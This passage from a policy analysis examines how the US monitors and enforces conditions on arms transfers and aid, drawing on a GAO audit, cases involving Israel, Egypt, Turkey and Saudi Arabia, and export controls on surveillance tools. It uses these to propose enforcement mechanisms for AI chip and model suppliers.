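A supplier of AI chips could adopt most of enhanced monitoring unchanged. The work would be easier than in Ukraine, because chips normally stay in one building and aren't used up in combat. Apart from breakdowns and disposal, a partner would have few innocent explanations for a missing batch, and the supplier could ask to see the dead chips. The supplier would still need an accurate initial list of the partner's chips, including any bought from a reseller or received from another government.

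Counting items does little to control software, which can be copied, but inspecting the place where a partner government keeps a model could still help enforce a security condition.

| Check | AI chips | Model weights on the partner's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the site before delivery | Works | Works, but must cover network security as well as locks and guards |
| Count the items | Works | Shows that the partner has the model, but not that nobody else does |
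| Look for tampering | Seals can show that someone has opened a server | A digital fingerprint can show that someone has altered the file, but not that someone has copied it |
| Confirm disposal | An inspector can see the destroyed chips | The partner cannot prove that it has deleted every copy |
| Find out what the partner uses it for | Does not work | Does not work |

Golden Sentry depends on people outside the programme to notice when a recipient breaks a purpose condition. This is likely to work even less well for AI. People in Guatemala City could see and photograph the Jeeps, but passers-by would not see an interior ministry using a model to pick out dissidents from phone records. Any evidence would be in usage logs, which the ministry may control.

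## From an incident report to a finding of violation

When defence officials at a US embassy suspect that a partner has broken the conditions attached to an American weapon, they must immediately tell the State Department, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) and the regional military command. DSCA logs the incident in a tracker, and State's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers then decides whether it was a violation. That office also oversees government-to-government arms sales, so the officials who judge a buyer's conduct work alongside those who manage its purchases.

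This division of labour is informal. According to GAO's 2025 audit, the office has investigated violations since about 2019, when its bureau told it to take over from another office. In July 2024, State's manual still made that other office responsible for reporting violations to Congress. State later deleted that provision, and in September 2025 the manual did not assign any office to investigate or report these violations.

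### What State must tell Congress

Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act creates two reporting duties, which the President has delegated to the Secretary of State. Under section 3(c), State must report "promptly" when it receives information that a substantial violation of any kind "may have occurred". A violation can be substantial because of the quantities involved or the gravity of its consequences. Section 3(e) covers only unauthorised transfers, but it applies to transfers of any size and requires a report "immediately". GAO reads it as applying once a transfer has happened, although under the U.S. Code, the duty arises when the President "receives any information" of one.

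Congress should therefore hear about a suspected substantial violation before anyone has proved it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* explains that a section 3(c) report doesn't have to reach any conclusion. But State officials told GAO that they typically don't consider reporting an incident until they have confirmed a violation. They then consult State's lawyers and write a memo to an under secretary, who decides whether the violation was substantial.

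Earlier administrations sometimes reported possible violations much faster. Israel used American aircraft to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor on 7 June 1981, and three days later the Secretary of State told Congress that this "may" have been a substantial violation. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a similar report took four weeks. In a recent case, State took 30 weeks to decide that an unauthorised transfer had occurred and report it. The older cases were easier because everyone already knew what had happened, but they show that an administration can report a suspected violation without first deciding whether one occurred.

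A suspected violation can also remain unresolved indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service found that between 1976 and March 2012 neither the President nor Congress formally determined that any country had committed a substantial violation, although Presidents said several times that Israel "may" have done so.

The State Department reported three violations to Congress between January 2019 and February 2025. In one, a partner had not properly secured American equipment, and State briefed Congress informally. The other two occurred in one country, where a hostile non-state group was operating American-supplied vehicles, and State sent written reports. State judged all three to be non-substantial, so none triggered the penalties in section 3.

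Congress can make its own finding by joint resolution, though the President can veto it. Committees also have a legal right to information about the findings that the President must report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles* (2020). But a committee is unlikely to ask about an incident it has never heard of.

### The tracker in February 2025

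DSCA's tracker contained 158 incidents in February 2025. State had received most of them between 2019 and 2024. GAO sorted them by whether the investigation was still open and whether the tracker included any information on its status or findings.

| | Some information | No information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Closed | 62 | 43 | 105 |
| Total | 82 | 76 | 158 |

The tracker had no status or finding for 76 incidents, or 48% of the total. It had some information on 62 closed cases, but this was often only a note of what the partner had done to correct the problem. Thirty of the 62 lacked a clear finding, such as whether a violation had occurred. The other 32 had one, which is 30% of closed cases and 20% of all incidents. The remaining 73 closed cases may include some decisions that nobody entered, since GAO found two confirmed violations that were missing from the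 tracker. Of the 53 open cases, 23 (43%) had been with State for more than three years.

The tracker is also incomplete. State officials can add information about incidents already in it but can't add new ones, and GAO found that it was missing three incidents that other sources had reported directly to State. Some State investigators did not have access to the email account that receives reports of possible violations. The audit does not cover weapons that American companies sell abroad under licence.

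The total of 158 incidents looks quite low, although Kathi Lynn Austin, who runs the Conflict Awareness Project, called it "extraordinary" in The Intercept's *The State Department Isn’t Telling Congress When U.S. Weapons Fall* (2025). Spread over more than 100 partners and about six years, it works out to roughly one incident per partner every four years, and it includes problems as ordinary as poor storage.

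How the incidents came to light may explain part of this. The press was the source for 12 (8%), partners themselves for 15 (9%), DSCA's inspection visits for four and intelligence for two. The partners' reports concerned lost items, storage problems and modifications. A defence ministry can admit to losing a missile without admitting to bad faith, but reporting that its troops had used one on civilians would be much more embarrassing. Self-reporting is therefore likely to work best for security conditions and worst for purpose conditions.

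### Putting the numbers into the formula

The tracker can help estimate one term in the enforcement formula, the probability of a finding once someone has detected a breach. Dividing the three violations reported to Congress by all 158 incidents gives a low estimate of 1.9%. Assuming that all 32 clear findings were findings of a violation, and dividing them by the 105 closed cases, gives a high estimate of 30%. Some of the 32 must have cleared the partner, so the true number of recorded violations is probably well below 32.

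In the invented example from the introduction, a partner would gain $10 million from a breach and lose $100 million if punished, and the probabilities of detection and punishment were both 0.8. The two estimates lead to opposite results:

- **Low estimate:** 0.8 × 0.019 × 0.8 × $100 million = $1.2 million, so the breach pays.
- **High estimate:** 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.8 × $100 million = $19.2 million, so it doesn't.

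The partner breaks even when the probability of a finding is about 16%.

However, the formula uses the share of real breaches that lead to a finding, and the tracker lists only suspected breaches. Many of the 158 incidents may have been innocent, and State would have been right not to find violations in those cases. If State found only the three violations it reported, it would still meet the 16% threshold as long as no more than 19 of the incidents were real breaches. The tracker includes five apparently unauthorised transfers that State could not confirm it had reported to Congress. If those five and the three reported cases were the only real breaches, State would have reported three out of eight, or 38%. State did not keep the records needed to tell which of these figures is closest.

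The tracker doesn't include undetected breaches, so we can't use it to estimate the probability of detection. The 0.8 in the example is probably far too high for purpose violations, which are hard for inspectors to notice. If that probability were 0.2, the expected cost would be $4.8 million even with the high estimate, and the breach would be profitable.

### What happened to particular cases

GAO's examples show that how a case is handled depends heavily on the official who gets it. In January 2023 State learned that a partner had moved American military vehicles between units of its own government. Officials asked the embassy for details, read the transfer agreements and consulted State's lawyers. By March they had decided that the move was not a violation but that the partner should still correct it. Two years later they were still working with the partner on the correction.

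In an April 2022 incident, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the tracker. The tracker showed the case as closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official, interviewed in March 2025, did not remember the alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, which had been reported in February 2020 and was still an open case.

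A slow investigation can also leave a possible violation unresolved when the government considers the next transfer. In November 2023 a partner may have tampered with an American weapon. By February 2025 the State Department had not finished investigating, and the US government was considering giving the same partner similar weapons. If the partner had been trying to learn how the weapon worked, a second delivery would give it more to study.

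GAO examined 12 incidents in detail, each involving a different partner. While those incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners. An allegation should not by itself stop every sale to an ally, and some of the partners may have done nothing wrong. GAO also chose the incidents to illustrate different kinds of case, so they don't represent the whole tracker, and the sales total grows the longer a case stays open. But State could document its findings or actions in only two of the 12 incidents, so for the other ten it is hard to see how the officials approving the sales could have taken the result into account.

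### Why findings are rare

State has no required steps or deadlines for these investigations, and its officials described their approach to GAO as ad hoc. They do not keep official records of their decisions about reporting to Congress, and had to search old emails to answer GAO's questions. A 1993 memo attached to one of the three reports to Congress set out a procedure, but the officials GAO interviewed had never heard of it. Officials said a partner's past violations would help them judge whether a new one was substantial, but the office has not kept consistent records of past violations.

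The office also seems to be short of staff time. GAO gives no headcount, but officials repeatedly cited competing responsibilities, and in its reply State linked three of GAO's six requested changes to additional resources. More staff might have finished some of the old cases but would not have changed the incentives. An office that is short of time will tend to put off work that nobody is demanding.

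Embassy officials have reasons not to report an incident. A Pentagon official told GAO that they might not inform State about badly secured night vision devices, because a report could disrupt the relationship with the partner. In four countries, officials said they might first work with the partner to fix a problem such as a missing lock, without immediately reporting it. That is probably the fastest way to get a lock fitted, but if embassies do this, State can't see that a partner has had the same problem at five depots.

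Delays can start before an incident reaches State. The tracker shows that 17 incidents reached State more than a month after they reached DSCA. In one case, DSCA, the military command and the embassy spent so long gathering facts that State did not learn of the incident for more than a year.

At the end of the process, officials may again consider the effect on foreign relations when deciding whether a violation is substantial. They also have little need for a formal finding, because the executive branch can suspend deliveries or refuse new orders without one. The Congressional Research Service notes that doing so leaves open whether a violation occurred. Officials can use these milder measures to put pressure on a partner without starting a process that might cut off its arms supply.

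Even when the government concludes that arms were misused, it may avoid applying that conclusion to particular incidents. According to The Intercept, the Biden administration told Congress in May 2024 that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American arms inconsistently with international law in some instances, but that wartime conditions made individual cases hard to attribute. Israel rejected the accusations, and in February 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the policy that had required such assessments. Even a firmer conclusion might not have settled whether Israel had violated U.S. arms law. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025) points out that neither of the two main arms transfer statutes explicitly requires recipients to follow international humanitarian law.

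### When the process works

State sometimes reaches a finding and acts on it. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the partner and redirected millions of dollars planned for it. It also confirmed the security violation involving fighter jets at unapproved bases and wrote to the partner about it. These two cases and a third, involving vehicles in the hands of a non-state group, are probably the three that State reported to Congress, because the types of violation match. If so, State called the transfer that led to the pause a non-substantial violation. A finding can therefore have consequences without reaching the threshold in section 3.

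Handling most incidents informally can also be reasonable. Many are minor, and a partner is more likely to admit to a storage problem if it expects help than if it expects an investigation. Officials may therefore have done a good deal of useful work on incidents that have no recorded finding. But State can handle an incident informally and still record the outcome. Officials at one embassy had heard nothing about the results of State's investigations and assumed that the incidents weren't violations. Embassies are supposed to take precautions against repeat violations, and DSCA considers past violations when choosing which countries to visit, so both need to know what State decided.

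The State Department had already introduced a procedure of this kind in 2023, for reports that a foreign force might have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials would first analyse the incident, then assess what it meant for policy, including whether there might have been a violation, and then decide how to respond.

State accepted all six of GAO's recommendations in September 2025. Under them, State would define the incidents that embassies should report, set deadlines for investigations, name the responsible office, record and share its findings, and establish a procedure for deciding what it must report to Congress. GAO lists all six as open, with notes on what State plans to do. On 1 September 2026 GAO's acting head wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to give personal attention to the recommendations on documenting investigations and deciding when to report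 to Congress. That letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), also gives some reason for optimism, because State had implemented 84% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. But GAO can't force an agency to comply, and a system it recommended in 2022 for tracking investigations was still unfinished when it completed the 2025 audit.

### Deadlines and defaults

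Congress could impose a deadline. The *Silver Shield Operational End Use Monitoring Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025, would give the government 180 days to decide whether a recipient had used American arms for serious violations of international humanitarian or human rights law. It would also require yearly figures on incidents that nobody had begun to investigate and on investigations stuck at one stage for more than a year. Those figures would make neglect much easier to see. However, the bill would also make a country ineligible for arms after an adverse finding, which could make officials even more reluctant to reach one about an important ally. They could still meet the deadline by deciding that the evidence was insufficient.

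At present, delay mostly benefits the partner, because sales can continue while a case is open. An AI supplier could reverse this in the contract. If an investigation passed its deadline because the partner had not supplied its records, the supplier would withhold new models and extra capacity until it received them. The supplier would need to require credible evidence before opening a case, or a rival could delay a partner's access with a false complaint. It should also give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for keeping the customer.

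Delay would do even more damage in an AI case than in an arms case, because a supplier may delete usage logs after a few months, while a rifle keeps its serial number for decades. If the supplier started investigating a year after the first report, as can happen with arms, the logs could already be gone. The duty to preserve logs should therefore begin when someone reports a possible breach, before anyone decides whether a breach occurred.

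## Withholding aid and arms as a punishment

Once a partner has its weapons, the United States can punish misuse mainly by withholding further aid or arms. The most severe such penalty, ineligibility under the Arms Export Control Act, requires a formal finding that US officials rarely make, so administrations have preferred smaller penalties that are easier to reverse.

### The smaller tools

The Leahy laws withhold aid from a unit instead of a whole country. The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) explains that they restrict certain assistance to a unit of a foreign security force if the Secretary of State or Defense has credible information that it committed a gross violation of human rights. That covers torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. Other units can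 still receive aid, which makes the penalty easier to impose on an ally.

In Colombia, US officials must submit details of every unit that will use the equipment and of the person and unit signing for it. They must finish the vetting before the assistance starts. When the United States can't tell in advance which units will receive its aid, the partner must agree to keep the aid from any unit the State Department lists as ineligible, so enforcement depends on another promise. The laws also cover assistance but not ordinary purchases, so they do little to constrain a government that pays for its own weapons.

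As a second tool, Congress can use its annual spending laws to withhold part of a country's aid until the Secretary of State certifies that the country has met certain conditions. It usually lets the Secretary waive those conditions in the national interest. A third tool is to remove a partner from a joint weapons programme, and the partner can then lose both the weapon and the work of building parts for it.

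The President can also pause a delivery without making any finding. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes this as one of several ways to change or end arms sales.

### Cluster bombs for Israel

In April 1978 the State Department publicly confirmed that Israel had used American cluster bombs, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, in southern Lebanon. According to the news agency NZPA's *Israelis used outlawed bombs*, the department said this violated both US arms law and restrictions Israel had accepted. Israel said it had used the bombs only against military targets. The response the department described was to hold discussions.

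Israel used cluster bombs in Lebanon again in 1982. In July President Reagan stopped shipments of cluster shells and related parts while he reviewed Israel's explanation. JTA's *Reagan Halts Shipment of Cluster Bombs to Israel Pending Review* reported that other military supplies continued. He soon made the suspension indefinite. By then he had sent Congress two classified letters. They apparently declared that there were grounds to believe Israel had broken its agreements, according to JTA's *Reagan in Policy Decision Suspends Indefinitely Delivery of Cluster Bombs to Israel*. The State Department's spokesman said the government planned no further action.

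An investigation was supposed to follow, but in October an official conceded that the United States was only "watching" the situation and was unlikely to reach findings soon, if at all, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scholar documents widespread Beirut cluster bombing*. Israel did not deny using the weapons and admitted that some had fallen in civilian areas.

The ban lasted six years. Reagan lifted it in December 1988 after Israel gave assurances that it would not use the bombs against civilians. An embassy spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Sales to Israel OKd* said there was no reason to keep the embargo if the sale would increase Israel's security, an argument that could have been made just as well in 1982, when the ban began.

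In 2006 Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon again, far more extensively than in 1982, according to Human Rights Watch. The State Department opened another inquiry. This time an Israeli embassy spokesman pointed out, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigates Israel's Use of Cluster Bombs*, that some of Israel's cluster bombs were not American-made or subject to US restrictions. Israel had become a major producer and exporter of cluster munitions, with a state-owned company making the shells and rockets. It is unclear whether the earlier embargo encouraged that industry, but by 2006 a new embargo could have affected only part of Israel's arsenal.

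### Egypt's conditional aid

Egypt receives about $1.3 billion a year in Foreign Military Financing, grant money for buying American weapons. For more than a decade, Congress has made part of it conditional on human rights. These conditions concern how Egypt treats its people rather than how it uses the weapons, so they are not strictly end-use conditions. They are still one of the best-documented tests of whether a supplier will withhold something from a partner it values.

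The administration and Congress withheld or redirected $750 million in aid to Egypt for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026). That is about 14% of the normal grants for those years. Congress was often stricter than the administration. MEDC (2024), a Washington group that follows US policy in the Middle East, reports that the Biden administration withheld part of the conditional money for its first three years. It says that in the last two years, members of Congress who thought this too lenient withheld more.

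Then war broke out in Gaza in October 2023, and the United States needed Egypt as a mediator. In September 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken waived the conditions on $225 million. He released another $95 million by reporting that Egypt was making progress in freeing political prisoners. The Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2024) describes this as the first time under Biden that officials had not redirected any of Egypt's military aid, and cites reports that the reason was Egypt's mediation between Israel and Hamas. But the service's running total of withheld money later rose by exactly $95 million, so Egypt apparently never received the money tied to prisoner releases.

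The wording of the law seems to have mattered. To release the $95 million of that year's money, the Secretary had to report progress on prisoners; citing national security in general terms was not enough. The 2024 spending law removed this obstacle by allowing a waiver for the full $320 million it withheld. It also moved the human rights conditions from the statute to an accompanying statement.

The 2026 law again withholds $320 million, just under a quarter of Egypt's military grant, which Congress has raised to $1.375 billion. The Secretary can waive this if the money is necessary for counterterrorism, border security or non-proliferation, or if releasing it is "otherwise important" to US national security. That last ground is broad enough that it would probably cover any partner the US considers worth arming. The Secretary must still give Congress a detailed justification and explain why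 Egypt can't meet the requirements.

On 1 October 2026 the State Department announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had waived the restriction on $320 million. Rubio told lawmakers that Egypt had played a "helpful role" in the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320M in military aid* (2026), which calls such waivers routine under both parties. A partner that expects a waiver three years out of four will treat a threat to withhold $320 million as an expected loss of $80 million.

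Other American decisions also gave Egypt reason to believe the relationship was safe. Between January 2024 and July 2025, the State Department notified Congress of $12 billion in major arms sales to Egypt, equal to more than nine years of military grants. Withholding grants also takes business from US defence contractors, because Egypt has to spend the money with them.

### National Security Memorandum 20

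President Biden tried to attach conditions to arms for many countries at once. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Safeguards and Accountability* (2024), known as NSM-20, required governments receiving weapons paid for by US taxpayers to promise in writing that they would follow international humanitarian law when using them, and would not arbitrarily restrict American humanitarian aid in war zones where they used them. Air defence systems and non-lethal equipment were exempt.

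The first deadline carried a penalty. Countries using the weapons in a war had 45 days to sign, and others had 180. Deliveries to any government that missed its deadline would stop until it signed. Seven governments at war, including Israel and Ukraine, gave their assurances in time.

The penalty for breaking the promise was much less definite. If the Secretary of State or Defense decided that a country's assurances were in doubt, that Secretary had 45 days to report to the President and propose next steps. These could range from "refreshing the assurances", which meant asking the country for new ones, to suspending deliveries.

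The first report, in May 2024, concluded that Israel had probably used American arms in ways that broke humanitarian law or fell short of best practice. It still judged the assurances of all seven governments "credible and reliable", so deliveries could continue. The State Department reasoned that individual violations do not disprove a country's overall commitment to the law if it investigates them properly. Israel had opened criminal investigations and was reviewing hundreds of incidents, but the department knew of no Israeli prosecutions for violations of the laws of war or for civilian harm since the war began.

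Israel had not shared complete information on whether its forces had used American weapons in the incidents under review. The department admitted that a reliable assessment can depend on facts that only the partner has. But NSM-20 set no penalty for failing to supply them, so a partner that expected its records to incriminate it was better off withholding them. The offices doing the assessments also received no extra resources.

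Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* points out that the report did not conclude that the United States had to suspend any transfers. The report also found no violation of a separate law that bars military aid to governments that restrict American humanitarian relief.

That same month, the administration held back a shipment of bombs for Israel. It could do this without accusing Israel of breaking its assurances, but the decision was also easy to undo. President Trump released the bombs after returning to office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel*, he also exempted Israel from a freeze on foreign aid and notified Congress of more than $8 billion in arms sales, and two attempts in the Senate to advance resolutions against sales to Israel failed by 15 votes to 83 and 15 to 82.

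NSM-20 lasted just over a year. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, dates the order repealing it to 21 February 2025, a few months before the Trump administration would have had to report on Israel's conduct. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Rescinds Biden's Arms Transfers Policy* (2025) reports that in March the administration also withdrew Biden's general policy on arms transfers, with no replacement at the time. That policy had barred any transfer if officials thought it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms in serious violations of the laws of war.

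The next president can revoke a condition that exists only by presidential order, so a partner facing a penalty may need only to wait for an election. Congress could write stricter terms into law, but there was little sign in 2026 that it would do so for Israel. A House spending bill for fiscal year 2027 would have provided $3.3 billion in military aid without conditions, according to *FY27 NSRP Approps bill* (2026), a summary of the April text by the Foundation for Middle East Peace, an advocacy group.

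### Turkey and Saudi Arabia

Turkey was buying the F-35 fighter and helping to build it. The first Trump administration removed Turkey from the programme after it bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that operating the two together would let Russia learn how to detect the jet. Turkey kept the S-400, and the Biden administration did not let it back into the programme.

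President Biden also stopped sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia because of its air campaign in Yemen. Sales of defensive weapons continued, and the administration lifted the restriction before leaving office. By then a truce had largely ended the Saudi air strikes, so it is hard to say how much the restriction helped to end them.

| Case | Condition or demand | Breach or concern | Sanction | Duration | Effect on conduct |
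|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1982 | Limits on using cluster munitions | Use in Lebanon, some of it in civilian areas | No cluster munitions; other arms continued | Six years | Israel used them again in 2006 |
| Egypt, aid for 2020–23 | Progress on human rights | Continuing abuses | $750 million withheld or redirected | Four years' aid | Some reported progress on prisoners, but serious abuses continued |
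| Israel, 2024 | Follow humanitarian law | Probable misuse in Gaza | None under NSM-20; one bomb shipment held separately | Until Trump released the bombs | Unclear |
| Turkey | Keep Russian air defences away from the F-35 | Purchase of the S-400 | Removal from the programme | Continued under the next president | Turkey kept the S-400 |
| Saudi Arabia | Limit harm to civilians in Yemen | Air strikes that killed civilians | No offensive weapons; defensive sales continued | Most of Biden's term | Unclear, because a truce intervened |

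### What the statistics show

*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) tests whether governments that received more US military aid cooperated more with the United States between 1990 and 2004. It measures cooperation from records of events between each government and the United States, and controls for how similar their preferences already were, since a like-minded government might cooperate without aid.

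Aid may change how a government behaves, but a government's behaviour may also affect how much aid it gets. The United States also chooses whom to help, so recipients may already differ from other countries. The study used models designed for each of these problems, as well as ordinary comparisons across countries and years.

It compared three theories. The "arms for influence" theory predicts that more aid brings more cooperation. The "lonely superpower" theory predicts that recipients will defy their supplier to avoid looking like puppets. Under the "reverse leverage" theory, large amounts of aid are a sign that the supplier depends on the recipient, perhaps for bases or intelligence, and the recipient is aware of this dependence.

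The results mostly fitted reverse leverage. With limited exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation, and governments that received aid cooperated less than those that received none. Washington also tended to reduce aid after a recipient became more cooperative and often increased it after one became less so, the opposite of a carrot-and-stick approach. Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, which summarises the study, adds that aid was less likely to win cooperation from formal allies, the partners most likely to receive advanced AI.

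The study measured foreign policy in general, which is different from whether a government keeps a specific promise about a specific weapon. It also tracked how much aid governments received, but not whether anyone had threatened to stop it. A clear threat to cancel one delivery over one breach could work even if large aid budgets win little goodwill. The data end in 2004, long before most of the cases in the table.

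A later article, *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation*, argues that aid meant to persuade governments to fight terrorists on their territory can succeed in some places but backfire where the recipient has more pressing strategic priorities. An AI supplier should therefore consider what the partner would have to give up to meet a condition. A health ministry can probably stop searching journalists' phone records easily, but an intelligence service that believes the searches protect the regime may be reluctant to.

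### The supplier's needs and the partner's alternatives

The usual explanations for why threats to withhold arms fail are that the supplier may need the partner too much to carry them out, or that the partner may be able to buy elsewhere. The cases suggest that the supplier's needs mostly affect whether it punishes the partner at all, while the partner's alternatives mostly affect whether the punishment changes anything.

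Egypt is good evidence that the supplier's needs affect enforcement, because the condition stayed roughly the same while those needs changed. The Biden administration withheld money before the Gaza war and waived the conditions once it wanted Egypt's help there. Two years later, another administration gave Egypt's help with Iran as its reason for waiving them. Egypt's human rights record had not improved comparably. The State Department's report on 2023 still listed unlawful killings, torture and political prisoners. US officials also approved at least $46 billion in sales to partners they were still investigating.

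Turkey is a partial exception, because the United States removed it from the F-35 program even though it was a NATO ally with a large army. But American officials thought that selling Turkey the aircraft would also harm the United States, by exposing the secrets of a plane its own pilots depended on. The United States suffers no such concrete loss when Egypt jails a critic.

Withholding arms is a weaker punishment when the recipient has alternatives. The embargo on cluster munitions for Israel lasted six years, but Israel had its own supply by the next war. Egypt flies Russian and French fighters as well as American ones and has reportedly considered Chinese jets, so losing one supplier would hurt it less than it once would have. Changing suppliers still takes an air force time and money, because it needs new spare parts and training. A ministry that uses a general-purpose AI model might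 switch to a competitor within weeks, provided it hasn't built its systems around the first model.

### Threats that work quietly

Counting sanctions can make threats look less effective than they are. When a threat works, the partner complies and the supplier has nothing to punish, so the cases that become public are disproportionately those in which the threat failed.

Egypt provides a rare documented success. During the first Trump administration, it tried to buy Su-35 fighters from Russia but backed away after US officials threatened sanctions under a law aimed at America's adversaries, according to the Congressional Research Service. The demand was clear and easy to check, and it came before Egypt had the aircraft. Egypt could also comply by buying other jets, whereas ending the repression of its opponents might have threatened the government's hold on power.

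The State Department's 2024 report similarly describes the Iraqi government as well aware of American scrutiny and of the trouble it would face if it misused US weapons. This is plausible because Iraq relies heavily on American assistance, but the department had an interest in believing that its own oversight worked.

Threats to withhold aid or arms are most likely to work unnoticed when they enforce conditions on transfer, because a defence ministry that decides not to resell a missile leaves no incident to record. Unnoticed success is a poor explanation of Egypt's human rights record, because the abuses continued in public while the money was at stake. Each waiver also makes the next threat less believable, including threats that would otherwise have worked in private.

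### When supply really stopped

The sanctions that took effect were mostly narrow. Reagan stopped supplying one class of munition, and Biden stopped supplying Saudi Arabia with offensive weapons but not defensive ones. Both could act without ending a relationship they valued. Even Turkey lost only one programme and stayed in NATO. The supplier loses less by imposing a narrow sanction, so the partner has more reason to believe it will follow through, but the sanction also hurts the partner less.

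It also helped when people other than those responsible for the relationship had a say in the decision. Members of Congress withheld money from Egypt that the State Department was ready to pay. Supply could also stop without a final finding. Reagan never completed the investigation that was meant to follow his suspension, but the bombs did not arrive for six years.

An AI supplier's contract could give each unit of a partner's government its own account. On credible evidence of misuse, the supplier could then suspend one account or one capability, such as searching for software flaws, while hospitals and tax offices kept their service. A supplier can suspend hosted access quickly, as the United States did in 2025 when it cut off Ukraine's access to satellite imagery.

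The supplier will probably also want a waiver, since it can't foresee every war. NSM-20's text was the better model because it allowed waivers only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" and required them to be as limited in time and scope as possible. Under a contract, a waiver could expire after 60 days unless the supplier renewed it with written reasons. The partner would regain access during an emergency without getting a permanent exemption.

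## Export licences for surveillance and intrusion tools

The United States imposed most of its penalties on partners after they already had American weapons. Export licensing lets a government act earlier, by blocking a company's sale. Licensing matters especially for surveillance equipment and spyware, which vendors often sell without the agreement between governments that accompanies the sale of a fighter jet.

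### How a licence controls use

An exporter first has to classify its product by checking whether it matches a technical description on an official control list. If it does, the exporter applies for a licence. In the EU, member states decide on applications under common rules set by *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers "dual-use" items that have both civilian and military uses. The applicant must identify the destination, the end user and the intended use. For a licence covering one customer, it normally also needs an end-use statement saying what the customer will do with the item.

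The licensing authority then considers the intended use, the risk of diversion, and its country's foreign policy and international obligations, including those on human rights. It can refuse the sale or approve it with conditions. A licence lasts up to two years unless the authority decides otherwise, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. If circumstances change after approval, customs officers can hold the goods at the border, but they must release them if the authority decides to keep the licence or does not reply in time, usually within ten working days.

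Some companies get a "global" licence, which can let them sell to several countries without seeking approval each time. These companies must normally run an internal compliance programme, and each member state decides what they must report about their sales.

The regulation's licensing articles don't require anyone to visit the customer after delivery, so they have no equivalent to the yearly counts of American missiles. An authority that learns of misuse can act only against the exporter.

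### Intrusion software and the security researchers

Control lists for dual-use goods come largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agree on what to control and each apply the list through their own laws. The list had no specific entries for cyber-surveillance until 2013. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), the group added them after a campaign by privacy and human rights organisations and revelations that security forces in North Africa had misused European surveillance tools.

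One of the 2013 entries covers internet surveillance systems. These sit on a telecoms company's network and index large amounts of traffic, so that an operator can search for a person or map who talks to whom. The other entries control the platforms that deliver intrusion software to a device and send it commands, but not the intrusion software itself. This makes sense because the platform stays with the police or intelligence agency that bought it, while a copy of the software ends up on every target's phone and often in the laboratory of whoever later examines the phone. A rule on the software could have required a journalist with an infected phone to get a licence before crossing a border.

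However, the entries also covered technology for developing intrusion software, and security researchers objected strongly. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's router, for example, will often write a small attack program to prove the flaw is real. Explaining the program to the manufacturer could count as exporting controlled technology. Under American rules, explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office can also count as an export.

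The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the entries in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to *Information Security Controls* (2021), by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, many commenters thought that the entries described the wrong things, that they would burden legitimate business with licence applications, and that the control on development technology could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The government dropped the proposal and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entries.

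In December 2017 Wassenaar published three changes. It added the term "command and control" to the entries to target malicious tools more precisely. It exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. It also exempted products that only provide basic software updates, which also deliver code to remote machines.

### The American rule

The Commerce Department issued its new rule in October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. That was more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. The United States had some controls in the meantime, because its older and stricter rules on devices for surreptitious listening already applied worldwide.

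The new rule requires a licence for the listed tools, but a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports permits most sales without one. The exception excludes a few embargoed countries altogether. It excludes most government buyers in a longer list of countries that raise security or weapons concerns, and many private buyers in some of them. An exporter also can't rely on the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on an information system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

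That restriction separates a company testing its own network from a police force breaking into a suspect's phone. Because the suspect has not agreed, a spyware vendor can't use the exception even for a friendly government. The final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022), adjusted the exception in May 2022 in response to comments. According to Mayer Brown, the department also added a matching restriction to a separate exception for encryption products, which might otherwise have covered some of the same tools.

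The rule probably affects few sales. For the product categories that already existed, the department counted 980 shipments in 2020, worth $39.1 million. Only 120 of them (12%), worth $1.9 million (5% of the total value), went to countries where the exception would not apply. The department had no comparable count for the new categories covering intrusion software.

### The EU's duty on unlisted tools

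Vendors can design new surveillance products faster than 42 governments can agree on how to describe them. Article 5 of the EU regulation therefore extends licensing to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that "are or may be intended" for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. If the exporter learns of the intended misuse through its own checks, it must notify the authority and wait for a decision.

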